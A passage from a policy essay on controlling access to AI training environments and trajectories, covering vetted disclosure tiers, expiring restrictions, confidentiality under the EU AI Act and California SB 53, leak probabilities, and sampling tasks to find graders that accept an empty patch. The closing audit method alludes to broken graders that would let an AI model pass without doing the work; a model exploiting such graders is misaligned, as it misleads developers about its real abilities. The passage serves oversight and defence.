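Somebody also has to run the vetted tier. In December 2011 an American advisory board recommended that Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had done similar bird flu research, publish their findings without the methods, and that the government give the full details to people who needed them. Officials could not quickly set up a workable way to share those details. In March 2012 the board supported publishing revised papers, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. A vetted tier for RL environments would similarly need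 an organisation, criteria and money before the first dangerous set of tasks arrived.

Restrictions should also expire. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, normally gives a company 90 days to fix one before publishing the details. The same deadline would suit exploits in trajectories. A yearly review makes more sense than a fixed release date for material such as a protocol for growing a virus, which no patch will make harmless.

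### Confidentiality and leaks

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps apply the Act to protect trade secrets and source code. They may request only what is strictly necessary, must secure it properly and must delete it once they no longer need it. They can share confidential information with foreign regulators under agreements that protect it adequately. California's public records law does not cover the incident reports and internal risk summaries that developers send to the state under SB 53, though officials may share incident reports with other parts of government.

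These rules make deliberate disclosure unlawful, but they can't rule out theft. In December 2020, hackers broke into the European Medicines Agency and took documents that Pfizer and BioNTech had submitted about their COVID-19 vaccine. Some appeared online the following month, and the agency said part of the material had been altered. A regulator holding hacking environments from several companies would be a more attractive target than any one of those companies.

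Information can also get out through lawful routes. The Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model, which gives more people access. Journalists and competitors can request EU documents, and officials must then decide whether commercial secrecy outweighs the public interest. In 2020, the EU's Court of Justice upheld the medicines agency's decision to release clinical study reports over a drug company's objections. An official who later joins a laboratory is legally bound to keep its rivals' secrets but will still know which of their methods worked.

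More readers mean more risk. If each of *n* holders has an independent chance *q* of leaking the material in a year, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − q)^n

If *q* is 1%, the chance is about 5% with five holders and about 39% with 50. The 1% is only an illustration, but the increase shows why vetted researchers should receive fewer dangerous items than the public receives harmless ones, and why a regulator should avoid collecting copies it will not read.

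Regulators would struggle to read everything anyway. At five minutes each, reading DeepSeek-V3.2's 24,667 coding tasks would take one official about 2,050 hours, more than a year's work. A sample can answer many of the same questions. If 1% of tasks have a broken grader, a random sample of 300 will include at least one with a probability of

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

The official has to choose the sample, because a company could otherwise leave out the embarrassing tasks. The files can stay on the developer's own machines, where the official can select 300 tasks, run each grader on an empty patch and take away only the results.
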